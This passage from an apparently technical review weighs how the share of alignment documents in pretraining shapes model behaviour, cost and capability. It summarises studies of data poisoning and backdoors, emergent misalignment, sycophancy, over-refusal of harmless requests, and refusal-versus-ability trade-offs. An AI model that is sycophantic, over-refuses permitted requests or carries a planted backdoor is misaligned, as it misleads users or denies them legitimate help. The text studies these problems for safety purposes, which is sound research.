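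The number of seeds needed depends on which curves the developer wants to tell apart. The straight line and the Emax curve are 15 points apart at 0.1%, so three runs per dose would be more than enough if the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points. The exponential and logistic curves are harder to separate because they predict drops of 8.2 and 3.3 points at that dose. For an 80% chance of telling them apart at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 3 runs at 0.1% and 3 controls if the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 11 of each if it is 4. These figures apply when the floor and steepness are already known, and estimating those too would take more runs.

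Six doses with three seeds each make 18 runs. At the model size Tice and colleagues used, these would take about 360,000 chip-hours, so in practice a developer would have to measure the curve on smaller models.

### Behavioural scores in published sweeps

When developers use regressions to choose mixtures, they rarely fit them to behaviour. Neither *Olmix* nor Poolside fitted one to a measure of safety. The closest examples are from Friedrich and colleagues, who fitted the rate of unsafe images, and Bao and colleagues, who fitted changes in a model's parameters. Each group varied only one source.

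More researchers have varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning, and they report response curves of several shapes. Some curves level off early. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training set with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

Other responses change direction as the share of safety data grows. *DataRx* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on school mathematics with varying amounts of safety data. With one safety dataset, a few examples made harmful requests succeed much less often, but larger shares sometimes made them succeed more often again. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the examples. None of the curves in the table above can turn back up, so a developer who fitted one of them would miss such a reversal.

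The rest of the mixture also affects behaviour. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) held the number of safety examples at 4,000 and raised the number of general examples from 4,000 to 20,000. The safety share fell from 50% to 17%, and the safety gains shrank.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, changed smoothly with the data mixture in one study and erratically in another. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raised the proportion of safety examples that include written reflection from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and over-refusal fell consistently. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) trained six versions of a Brazilian Portuguese model with between 10% and 60% general data, and reported over-refusal rates from 5.4% to 21.2% on 184 prompts. That range is too wide to be explained by the sampling of prompts, but each share was run only once, so chance differences between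 runs could account for part of it.

Developers could fit a surface to the results of these experiments, but they often just pick the best combination they tested. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested three amounts of safety data with each of five amounts of data meant to reduce over-refusal. The researchers chose 1,200 examples of each because that gave the best balance.

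*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested synthetic documents meant to keep a model that learns to exploit flaws in its grading from becoming misaligned more broadly. The documents made up 50%, 10% or 1% of the training text, from about 56,000 documents at the largest share to 1,500 at the smallest. Misalignment was above the baseline at all three shares and slightly higher at the smaller ones. A curve fitted to these results would be almost flat over a fiftyfold range of shares. Either the documents' effect is already complete at 1%, or the misalignment comes from something else, such as the extra training.

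Estimating the shares from a model's output has proved easier than predicting its behaviour from the shares. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training text with toxic text, then estimated the toxic share from the text the model generated. The estimates rose with the true share and had small errors, so the method works at least for toxic shares this large. But it identifies kinds of text, not choices between actions.

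### Does predictable loss make behaviour predictable?

There is a simple argument that behaviour can be predicted from the shares. A model's behaviour depends entirely on the probabilities it gives to tokens, and loss measures those probabilities, so mixing laws that predict loss accurately should predict behaviour too.

Some evidence links behaviour to loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on harmful material such as risky financial advice, misbehaviour on unrelated questions usually rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. However, this relationship holds within a single kind of training. Using loss to choose a mixture requires that models trained on different mixtures behave alike at equal loss.

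*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that models with different pretraining had similar losses during later fine-tuning on aligned examples. They also behaved about equally well when writing freely, but prompts designed to trigger a particular rule showed that some models followed it more reliably than others. No single formula could therefore predict that reliability from the fine-tuning loss.

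Replacing yes-or-no scores with a continuous measure of propensity might not make behaviour as predictable as loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea for ability in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did when the score was that answer's probability relative to the other options, although this score is also continuous. Converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further, and using the Brier score, another continuous measure, did not restore them. The correlations weakened mostly because the probabilities of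 the wrong answers also change and are harder to predict.

Their experiments varied compute, not mixtures, but comparing two answers causes the same difficulty in both cases. For one question, lowering the probability of the misaligned answer from 45% to 9% requires raising d by 2.1, from 0.2 to 2.3. Each answer in the earlier example has a log-probability of about −60. If a mixing law predicts each with an independent error of 1%, or 0.6, the error in d is about 0.85. That is 40% of the required increase, and as large as the change the Emax curve predicts at a share of 0.1%.

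A developer can avoid part of this problem by fitting the curve to d instead of predicting the two losses separately. Anything that makes both answers easier to predict, such as general familiarity with the subject, then cancels out, and averaging over many questions reduces the remaining errors. The reply is therefore partly right, because a continuous score reduces noise and can show changes in small models that a rate would miss. But the score has to compare the two answers, and it is still unclear whether d follows the shares as smoothly as loss does.

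A developer must also convert the average of d back into a rate. If d varies between questions along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the rate of misaligned choices is Φ(−μ/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fall from 45% to 9% then requires the mean to rise by 1.2 standard deviations. But the mean can also rise because the model becomes more certain on questions it already answered well, while it keeps choosing the misaligned action on a few others. Those few may matter most for safety, so the developer would need to fit the rate as well as the mean, and check both against what the model does when it acts or writes freely.

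## Would a safety share tuned on small models hold for a large one?

Data mixtures ranked by loss often keep the same order as models grow, but a developer can't assume this holds when they are ranked by the dispositions they produce. Hardly anyone has varied the amount of safety text at several model sizes. Most of the evidence comes from studies that tested a single amount at two or more sizes, and from fine-tuning.

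A share tuned on small models could be wrong for a large one because the small models could not follow the test well enough for it to show an effect, or because a large model generalizes more broadly from the same documents. Post-training could also erase or amplify the effect of pretraining to different degrees in small and large models.

### When a small model can only guess

Suppose a model understands a fraction u of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. If p is its rate of misaligned choices on the questions it understands, then

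observed rate = u × p + (1 − u) / 2

In the measured score, any change in p is therefore multiplied by u, the share of questions the model understands. Alignment documents lowered misalignment by 36 points in the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues. In a model that understood a tenth of the questions, the same effect would show up as a drop of less than 4 points.

Something like this may have happened in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which inserted short first-person comments, based on a written list of principles, into about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. One set of models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, and the other had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from including the comments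 throughout pretraining.

| Test and comparison | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas, against no comments | about 2 | 18 |
| Moral dilemmas, against comments only at the end | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the principles, against comments only at the end | about 7 | 14 |

In dilemmas, the larger models trained on comments from the start also put truthfulness and justice first, while the other larger models favoured learning and creativity. At the smaller scale, every model favoured learning and creativity, so a developer who ran only the small models would have concluded that the comments hardly affect choices in dilemmas. Minder and colleagues compared comment designs only at the smaller scale, so a different design might be best for the larger model.

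The cause of the growth is unclear. The larger models had less than twice as many parameters as the smaller ones but were trained on five times as much text, which would include about five times as many comments if the share stayed the same. Each condition was also run only once.

Other results suggest a minimum size for some safety behaviour. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, reports that scores in three model families rose almost linearly with model size up to about 4 billion parameters. In Baines and colleagues' midtraining experiments, the documents had no effect on a model of that size.

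Some safety outcomes do change measurably in much smaller models. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inserted a label after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, marking the passage as safe or unsafe. It tested models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the labels made attacks less successful at every size. But recognising harmful text is a different skill from choosing honesty in a dilemma, and the best share of safety data for one might not suit the other.

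### Sycophancy changes with size in both directions

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is one of the few tendencies that researchers have compared across many model sizes. According to *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), early work by Perez and colleagues found that it increases with size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the opposite in small models that process images and text, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size.

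Differences in training can matter as much as size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) scored Alibaba's Qwen models on resistance to sycophancy. The score rose from 2.6 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to 6.4 for the 4-billion-parameter version, but the older Qwen3 scored 13.1 at 4 billion parameters. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how strongly social cues in a prompt sway a model, also found a wide spread among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

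A low rate can also reflect inability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 gave in to the hint on none of 100 problems, while the far stronger GPT-5.1 gave in on 8. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to argue its way to a wrong answer on a hard problem.

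These studies compare finished assistants, which differ in more than size, so we can't use them to predict how a safety share tuned on small models would work on a large one. But they show that the starting rate can rise or fall as models grow, so a sweep needs a control trained without safety data at every size.

### Do larger models learn more from the same examples?

In fine-tuning, larger models often respond more strongly to a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted 100 examples that taught models to misjudge any text containing a chosen phrase. The error rate was more than twice as high with 3 billion parameters as with 770 million. It levelled off at larger sizes because the 3-billion-parameter model was already wrong almost every time.

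Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment in models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. The correlation between model size and the resulting misalignment on unrelated questions was 0.67. Only the two open assistants above 200 billion parameters showed emergent misalignment with both random seeds, and most of the smaller models never showed it.

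However, the models came from four families that were trained differently, and the trend may not hold at smaller sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were less misaligned, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Model size could matter because larger models have learned more tasks well. In experiments with an artificial language, Askin and colleagues found that bad habits spread further to other subjects when the model had already mastered the task. If good habits spread in the same way, a larger model would need fewer alignment documents. All these results come from fine-tuning, though, mostly on bad examples.

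### Elasticity and post-training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term elasticity for a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety declined faster once the unsafe training began. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretrained state.

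This pattern grew stronger with size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with more pretraining across versions of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. But Ji and colleagues measured elasticity only in fine-tuning. Larger models may also learn faster from any new examples, including unsafe ones, which would produce a similar early drop without any tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour.

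Their theory treats the datasets a model has learned from as springs joined end to end. When further training disturbs the model,

change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / (size of dataset i)

The model therefore loses its fit to a small dataset much faster than to a large one. Alignment text in pretraining could make good behaviour part of what the model returns to, but if that text is only 1% of the data, the model might instead return to the other 99%. Tice and colleagues' results match the direction the formula predicts, because post-training undid less of the benefit in the model that had seen the most aligned documents. However, the models also differed in when they saw those documents.

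Post-training can also amplify different parts of the same mixture at different model sizes. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on mathematics problems with solutions in several formats, then applied reinforcement learning. Afterward, models with 150 million parameters mostly used one style of computer code, while those with one billion tended to use ordinary language. In another test at the smaller size, doubling the amount of one source barely changed how often the base model used each format, but it reversed which format became dominant after reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds that models can also retain several pretrained strategies through reinforcement learning and use them for different problems.

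Those experiments concern answer formats, but post-training matters for dispositions too. In Minder and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, the gain on moral dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers matched the style of the pretraining comments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter models on 41 million tokens of documents about intended behaviour. Combined with fine-tuning, this training cut harmful actions in simulated office tasks from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. In one of the models, fine-tuning that included written reasoning, without the documents, caught up with the combined approach as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 1,250 to 80,000.

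OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini. Three versions received 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, the same amount of their misaligned documents, or neither. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the three still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less than in the original experiment. On agentic tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. The model and its post-training both differed from those in the original experiment, so the result can't be attributed to size. It suggests that proxies with light post-training could overstate how much the documents would help a model with heavier post-training.

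### A dose tuned at one size and tried at two others

The most direct test of transfer used a more complicated intervention. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in a specially marked mode. They then fine-tuned the models to give harmful advice with the mode on, and tested them with it off. The documents were meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading outside the mode.

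They tried nine doses on a 120-billion-parameter model, from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. The smallest had little effect, and 300 million worked best:

| Tokens of documents | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| 300 million, main experiment | 21% | 17% |
| 300 million, repeated for the sweep | 26% | 19% |
| 1.8 billion | 38% | 26% |

The increase at 1.8 billion tokens is probably real, because it is larger than the difference between the two runs at 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with too many documents, the descriptions of bad behaviour outweigh the condition attached to them. Documents about well-behaved AI might not have this problem.

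The settings tuned on this model did not transfer well to the smaller and larger models in the same family. They had no consistent benefit at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, they reduced broader misalignment but made little difference to harmful advice. The dose sweep covered only the middle size, so the best dose may differ at the other sizes, or another setting may have suited only the middle model.

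### Three predictions for the required dose

If M is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens, a simple rule for the share needed to reach a given effect is

required share = c × M^(−a) × T^(−b)

where c is a constant. If a and b are both zero, the share is constant. Mixture methods usually make this assumption for loss, and Friedrich and colleagues' experiment with unsafe images gives it some support for behaviour, though at a single model size.

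If a is 0 and b is 1, the number of safety tokens is constant, so their share falls as training gets longer. This prediction is based on Souly and colleagues' finding that it took about 250 documents to create a backdoor at every model size they tested.

If a is above zero, larger models need a smaller share even when the run length stays the same. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152 for recall of facts. The fine-tuning results above point in the same direction, as do the results in *Beyond Safe Data*, where models trained on the safety labels only in post-training rapidly got better at recognising unsafe text as size increased. The researchers suggest that larger models may need the labels only in the later part of pretraining.

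The last two predictions are hard to tell apart in practice because developers usually increase model size and training length together, and under both predictions that lowers the required share.

None of this evidence measures how the required amount of alignment text changes with model size. It gives some reason to expect a share that works in a small model to be more than enough in a larger one, but heavier post-training could raise the share needed. An excessive share can also be harmful, as the 1.8-billion-token result shows.

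### An experiment that would decide

To tell the predictions apart, a developer has to vary model size and training length independently. The table is based on an illustrative assumption that a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens shows half the full effect at a safety share of 0.2%. The next three columns give the share that the other models would need for the same effect under each prediction.

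| Parameters and tokens | Constant share | Constant count | Share falls with size | Chip-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 550 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 5,000 |
| 3.5 billion, 550 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.44% | 10,000 |
| 6.9 billion, 550 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 6.9 billion, 138 billion | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 5,000 |

Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for one run. If chip-hours are proportional to parameters times tokens, one seed of the whole design, with safety shares of 0, 0.1%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%, would take 200,000 chip-hours. Three seeds would take 600,000, as much as 30 of Tice and colleagues' runs. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the three seeds would cost $1.2 million, less than half the cost of the Olmo 3 project.

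Every run should use each safety document only once, so that repetition can't explain a difference between model sizes. The largest dose needs 5.5 billion unique tokens, about as many as Tice and colleagues generated for good behaviour.

Before running the full design, the developer should train the smallest model at safety shares of 0 and 1%, which takes 10,000 chip-hours. If it can't reliably identify the deceptive option in a scenario, the experiment needs simpler questions or a larger smallest model. All the models then need the same post-training, with measurements before and after. Post-training adds little compute if it resembles the supervised stage Tice and colleagues used, which took about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of base training.

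A version that uses less compute would train one base model at each of the three sizes and vary the safety text only in the last 50 billion tokens. It would take about 80,000 chip-hours with the same five shares and three seeds, but it would not test the effect of training length or of documents used early in pretraining.

Both designs cover only a fourfold range of model sizes. Adding a 28-billion-parameter model would extend the range to sixteenfold, and each full run would take 80,000 chip-hours.

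## What does safety data cost in capability, and how can the trade-off be set?

Text that improves a model's behaviour could also make it less capable. To check this, Tice and colleagues ran seven capability tests on their post-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models. The table compares the baseline with the three models trained on aligned documents alongside ordinary web text.

| Test | No documents | Throughout | Midtraining only | Final stage only |
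|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE (letters within words) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
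| Average | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The average fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. ARC Easy and PIQA account for about two thirds of the fall in the model that saw the documents throughout, while MMLU and PIQA account for most of it in the other two. Instruction following hardly changed in any of the three models.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Each model was trained only once, so chance variation is best estimated from other pretraining experiments. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a 3-billion-parameter baseline ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.56 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.03 for one with 3.3 billion. If the standard deviation of a single run is 0.5 points, the difference between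 two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A drop of 2 points is almost three times that, and a drop of 4 points is almost six times.

Scores on single tests vary more than averages across tests. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs that differed only in the last 10% of their training data had almost the same average score, but their ARC Easy scores ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly between seeds in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the order of the data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues also tested their models after post-training, which adds more random variation.

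Their other models provide a better check. The table gives the average scores when they added aligned or misaligned documents to ordinary web text, and when they added aligned documents to web text with the discussion of AI removed.

| When the documents appeared | Aligned, ordinary text | Misaligned, ordinary text | Aligned, AI text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Throughout | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
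| Midtraining only | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Final stage only | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

On the filtered text, aligned documents lowered the average score by at most one point. The filtered model that saw aligned documents throughout matched its baseline on ARC Easy and PIQA, but fell from 0.35 to 0.24 on school mathematics. The weakest tests differed between models, which suggests that the documents don't damage particular abilities. The six models with aligned documents average about 1.5 points below their respective baselines, which is probably a better estimate of the loss in capability than the 4-point drop in one of them.

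### Why displaced text cannot explain it

A developer might expect safety text to lower ability because it takes the place of ordinary text. The Chinchilla law gives the size of this effect. Its data term is B/T^β, so losing 1% of T tokens raises the loss by about

0.01 × β × B/T^β

With the commonly used constants B = 411 and β = 0.28, the data term at 500 billion tokens is about 0.22, and the loss rises by about 0.0006. Changing only the random seed usually changes the loss by more, with a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the OpenEuroLLM experiments. Even if the data term were 1, the loss would rise by only 0.003.

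Tice and colleagues added the documents to a full-length run, so the models lost no ordinary text, but the run was 1% longer. They estimate that training a whole model costs about $35,000, so the extra training costs about $350, plus the cost of generating the documents.

Tice and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, the creators of their web text had tuned it on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding untuned text may move the mixture away from a local optimum. Scores did fall mostly on those four tests. But a score changes very little close to an optimum, so it is hard to see how 1% of new text could lower the PIQA score by 11 points. Second, the models given documents throughout received their data in a different order, which may have shifted their scores. This can't explain the drop in the models given documents late, because those started from the baseline's pretraining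 checkpoint.

The final-stage models went through another disturbance, because the researchers raised the learning rate again for the last billion tokens after it had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining. However, the final-stage model trained on misaligned documents went through the same change and matched the baseline's average.

The PIQA scores are the best evidence of a real effect. Models trained on ordinary web text scored 0.55 with aligned documents and 0.54 with misaligned ones when the documents were included throughout training. With either type, they scored 0.58 when the documents were included only in midtraining and 0.63 when they were included only in the final stage. These similar scores suggest that synthetic text in general lowered performance, regardless of its content. But aligned documents did not lower PIQA scores by more than a point in models trained on filtered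 text, so this explanation is also incomplete.

A developer could investigate the drop without pretraining again by rerunning only the final stage and post-training, which together use about 5 billion tokens, or 1% of the full run. Five runs with aligned documents and five with neutral documents from the same generators would take about a tenth of the computation needed to train one model. Comparing them would show how much of the drop is noise and how much comes from synthetic text of any kind.

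Other pretraining experiments found little or no loss of capability. Maini and colleagues report that models trained with rewritten harmful text and refusals did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on raw web text. In the follow-up by Sam and colleagues, models trained on this kind of material from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 36.1% for models trained only on safe text. Most of that gain came from a trivia test, perhaps because the rewritten text included facts that the safe-only models never saw. Li and colleagues found that a moderate amount of toxic text raised MMLU scores.

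### Choosing a share with two outcomes

Suppose a sweep has produced two fitted functions of the mixture x: C(x), the average ability score, and M(x), the rate of misaligned choices. A developer could combine them in a weighted sum and maximise

C(x) − λ × M(x)

where λ is the number of ability points the developer would give up to remove one point of misalignment. The difficulty is that few developers could defend a particular value of λ.

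A developer can use a Pareto front instead of choosing a weight in advance. The front consists of the mixtures for which neither outcome can improve without the other getting worse. The developer can discard every other mixture and then choose among those on the front.

Another option is to set a ceiling M* on misalignment and find the most capable mixture below it. If s is the safety share, N the number of unique safety tokens, T the length of the run and k the most passes allowed, the problem is

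maximise C(x)

subject to M(x) ≤ M*, s ≤ kN/T, xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and x₁ + … + x_K = 1

Chen and colleagues solve a problem of this form in *Olmix*, with the limit on repetition but no limit on misalignment.

If the developer freezes the ratios among the other sources, s is the only variable left. The table below uses invented numbers. The run has 500 billion tokens, and the developer allows ten passes over the collection's 500 million unique tokens. Ability falls by 2 points for each 1% of safety text, and misalignment follows the Emax curve from the earlier example.

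| Safety share | Passes | Ability | Misalignment | Weighted sum, λ = 0.05 | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.0 | 45% | 46.8 | 26.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 48.8 | 26% | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 48.5 | 17% | 47.7 | 40.0 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 48.0 | 12% | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 47.0 | 9% | 46.6 | 42.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 45.0 | 7% | 44.7 | 41.5 |

With λ at 0.05, the best share of safety text in the table is 0.25%, and with λ at 0.5 it is 1%. All six mixtures are on the Pareto front, because each increase in the share lowers both misalignment and ability. Suppose another mixture, with a different ratio of code to web text, scored 47.5 for ability and 14% for misalignment. It would not be on the front, because the mixture with 0.5% safety text does better on both.

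With a misalignment ceiling of 20%, the developer would choose a safety data share of 0.25%, the smallest in the table that meets the ceiling. The limit on repetition rules out the 2% share. If the collection had only 50 million unique tokens, the largest permitted share would be 0.1%, where misalignment is 26%. No permitted share would meet the ceiling, so the developer would have to write more documents or accept more misalignment.

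Using a weighted sum can also rule out reasonable choices. If misalignment followed the logistic curve, which hardly falls at very small doses, a share of 0.1% would still be on the front. But it would not maximize the weighted sum for any value of λ, because either zero or 0.25% would always score higher.

### How uncertainty about behaviour moves the answer

The developer in this example knows the misalignment curve exactly, but in practice several curves fit the two doses that Tice and colleagues tested. The next table gives the share at which each curve reaches 20% misalignment, and the misalignment that would result if the developer trusted the Emax curve and used a 0.19% share.

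| True curve | Share needed for 20% | Ability lost at that share | Misalignment at a share of 0.19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emax | 0.19% | 0.4 points | 20% |
| Exponential | 0.43% | 0.9 points | 31% |
| Logistic, h = 2 | 0.43% | 0.9 points | 35% |
| Linear | 0.69% | 1.4 points | 38% |

The required share varies almost fourfold, from 0.19% to 0.69%, depending on the curve. Using 0.69% when 0.19% would have been enough lowers ability by one point unnecessarily, whereas using 0.19% when the true curve is linear leaves the result 18 points below the ceiling. A developer who cannot tell the curves apart should therefore choose the larger share. The argument is weaker if ability falls by more than 2 points per 1%, or if too many documents make behaviour worse again.

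Uncertainty matters even when the shape of the curve is known. To be about 95% confident of meeting the ceiling, the developer can replace the first constraint with

predicted M(x) + 1.64 × standard error ≤ M*

If the standard error is 4 points, the prediction has to be about 13% instead of 20%, which raises the share of safety text on the Emax curve from 0.19% to 0.42%. Extra runs that reduce the standard error therefore reduce the amount of safety text needed.

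### Trade-offs in fine-tuning

Researchers have measured the trade-off more often in fine-tuning than in pretraining, usually with examples of refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety data for Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. Larger shares made the models safer and did even more to keep them safe through later fine-tuning, but the quality of ordinary answers gradually declined. At very high shares, the models lost more quality without becoming meaningfully safer.

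Training on safety examples alone can greatly reduce capability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, 4,000 such examples cut the success rate of one set of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 54 to 9. Guessing would score 25, so the model must often have failed to give an answer. The researchers found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Adding 12,000 general examples raised the MMLU score to 63, but the attacks then succeeded 15.3% of the time.

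LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, largely removed the conflict between safety and capability. When trained this way on the safety examples alone, the model scored 53 on MMLU, and attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time. The capability lost to safety data therefore depends on how the developer trains on it as well as on its share.

Over-refusal is often the main drawback of safety data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless requests. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled attacks lowered this to 14% to 17%, but attack success rose by 3 to 5 points. More general data does not always reduce over-refusal so predictably. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the over-refusal curve was erratic and bent at a general-data share of 40% to 50%.

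*DataRx* uses shares of safety data closer to those in pretraining. With one safety example for every hundred task examples, task accuracy generally stayed within about 2% of its level without safety data. The choice of safety data mattered far more. Without any safety data, attacks on a Llama model succeeded 20% of the time on average. Adding random examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised this to 59%, while adding random examples from the Aegis dataset lowered it to 7.5%.

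These trade-offs may not carry over to pretraining. Safety examples often make up a tenth or more of a fine-tuning set, and a model can forget general skills that the set doesn't train. When safety data is 1% of pretraining, the other 99% keeps training those skills. Refusal examples also teach refusal directly, while many alignment documents describe an AI system choosing between courses of action. Post-training then changes how readily the model refuses. Sam and colleagues did include refusals in their pretraining experiment, and using the safety material earlier made models more willing to answer harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, although they mention a modest effect in their introduction.

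### Methods that search for several goals at once

Some recent mixing methods include safety among their goals, but the clearest examples apply to later stages of training. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea behind DoReMi to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It trains a specialist model for each task, such as coding, helpfulness or harmlessness, instead of a single reference model. It then gives more weight to the tasks where the general model's loss is furthest above the specialist's. The method beat an equal mixture by up to 9.42% on average. Its loss suits safety better than the pretraining loss because it compares a good answer with a bad one. Alignment documents do not come in such pairs, so a pretraining method would need another way to make a similar comparison.

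Dou and Yang (2026), in *MOSAIC*, searched for a fine-tuning mixture that would make a model resist attacks, answer harmless requests and follow instructions. In each of five rounds, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a million tokens, examined its failures and adjusted the data. The first mixture, which was 50% safety data, raised the safety score from 2.8 to 3.2 out of 5 but lowered the score for answering harmless requests from 4.7 to 3.6. By the third round, the safety share had fallen to 35%, but the safety score had risen to 4.5.

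They then compared the final model with one trained on a random mixture, using outside tests:

| Model | Successful attacks (Crescendo) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91% | 7.2% | 74.7% |
| Random mixture | 17% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Final MOSAIC mixture | 63% | 5.2% | 78.2% |

The model fine-tuned on the random mixture resisted attacks much better than the final MOSAIC model, so neither is better on every measure. A developer with a strict limit on successful attacks might have to reject the final MOSAIC model, even though it is the more useful assistant.

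The last three rounds all used the same shares of the three datasets, but the safety score went from 4.5 to 4.0 and then 4.7. Dou and Yang attribute the changes to which examples they chose within each dataset, though with one run per round, some of the variation could be chance. If Dou and Yang are right, a response surface based only on dataset shares would miss much of what determines the result.

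*GRAPE* (2025) adjusts the pretraining mixture to serve several target tasks, using validation loss on each as a stand-in for performance. A developer could add alignment documents as another target, but the method, like DoReMi, would measure only the loss on them.
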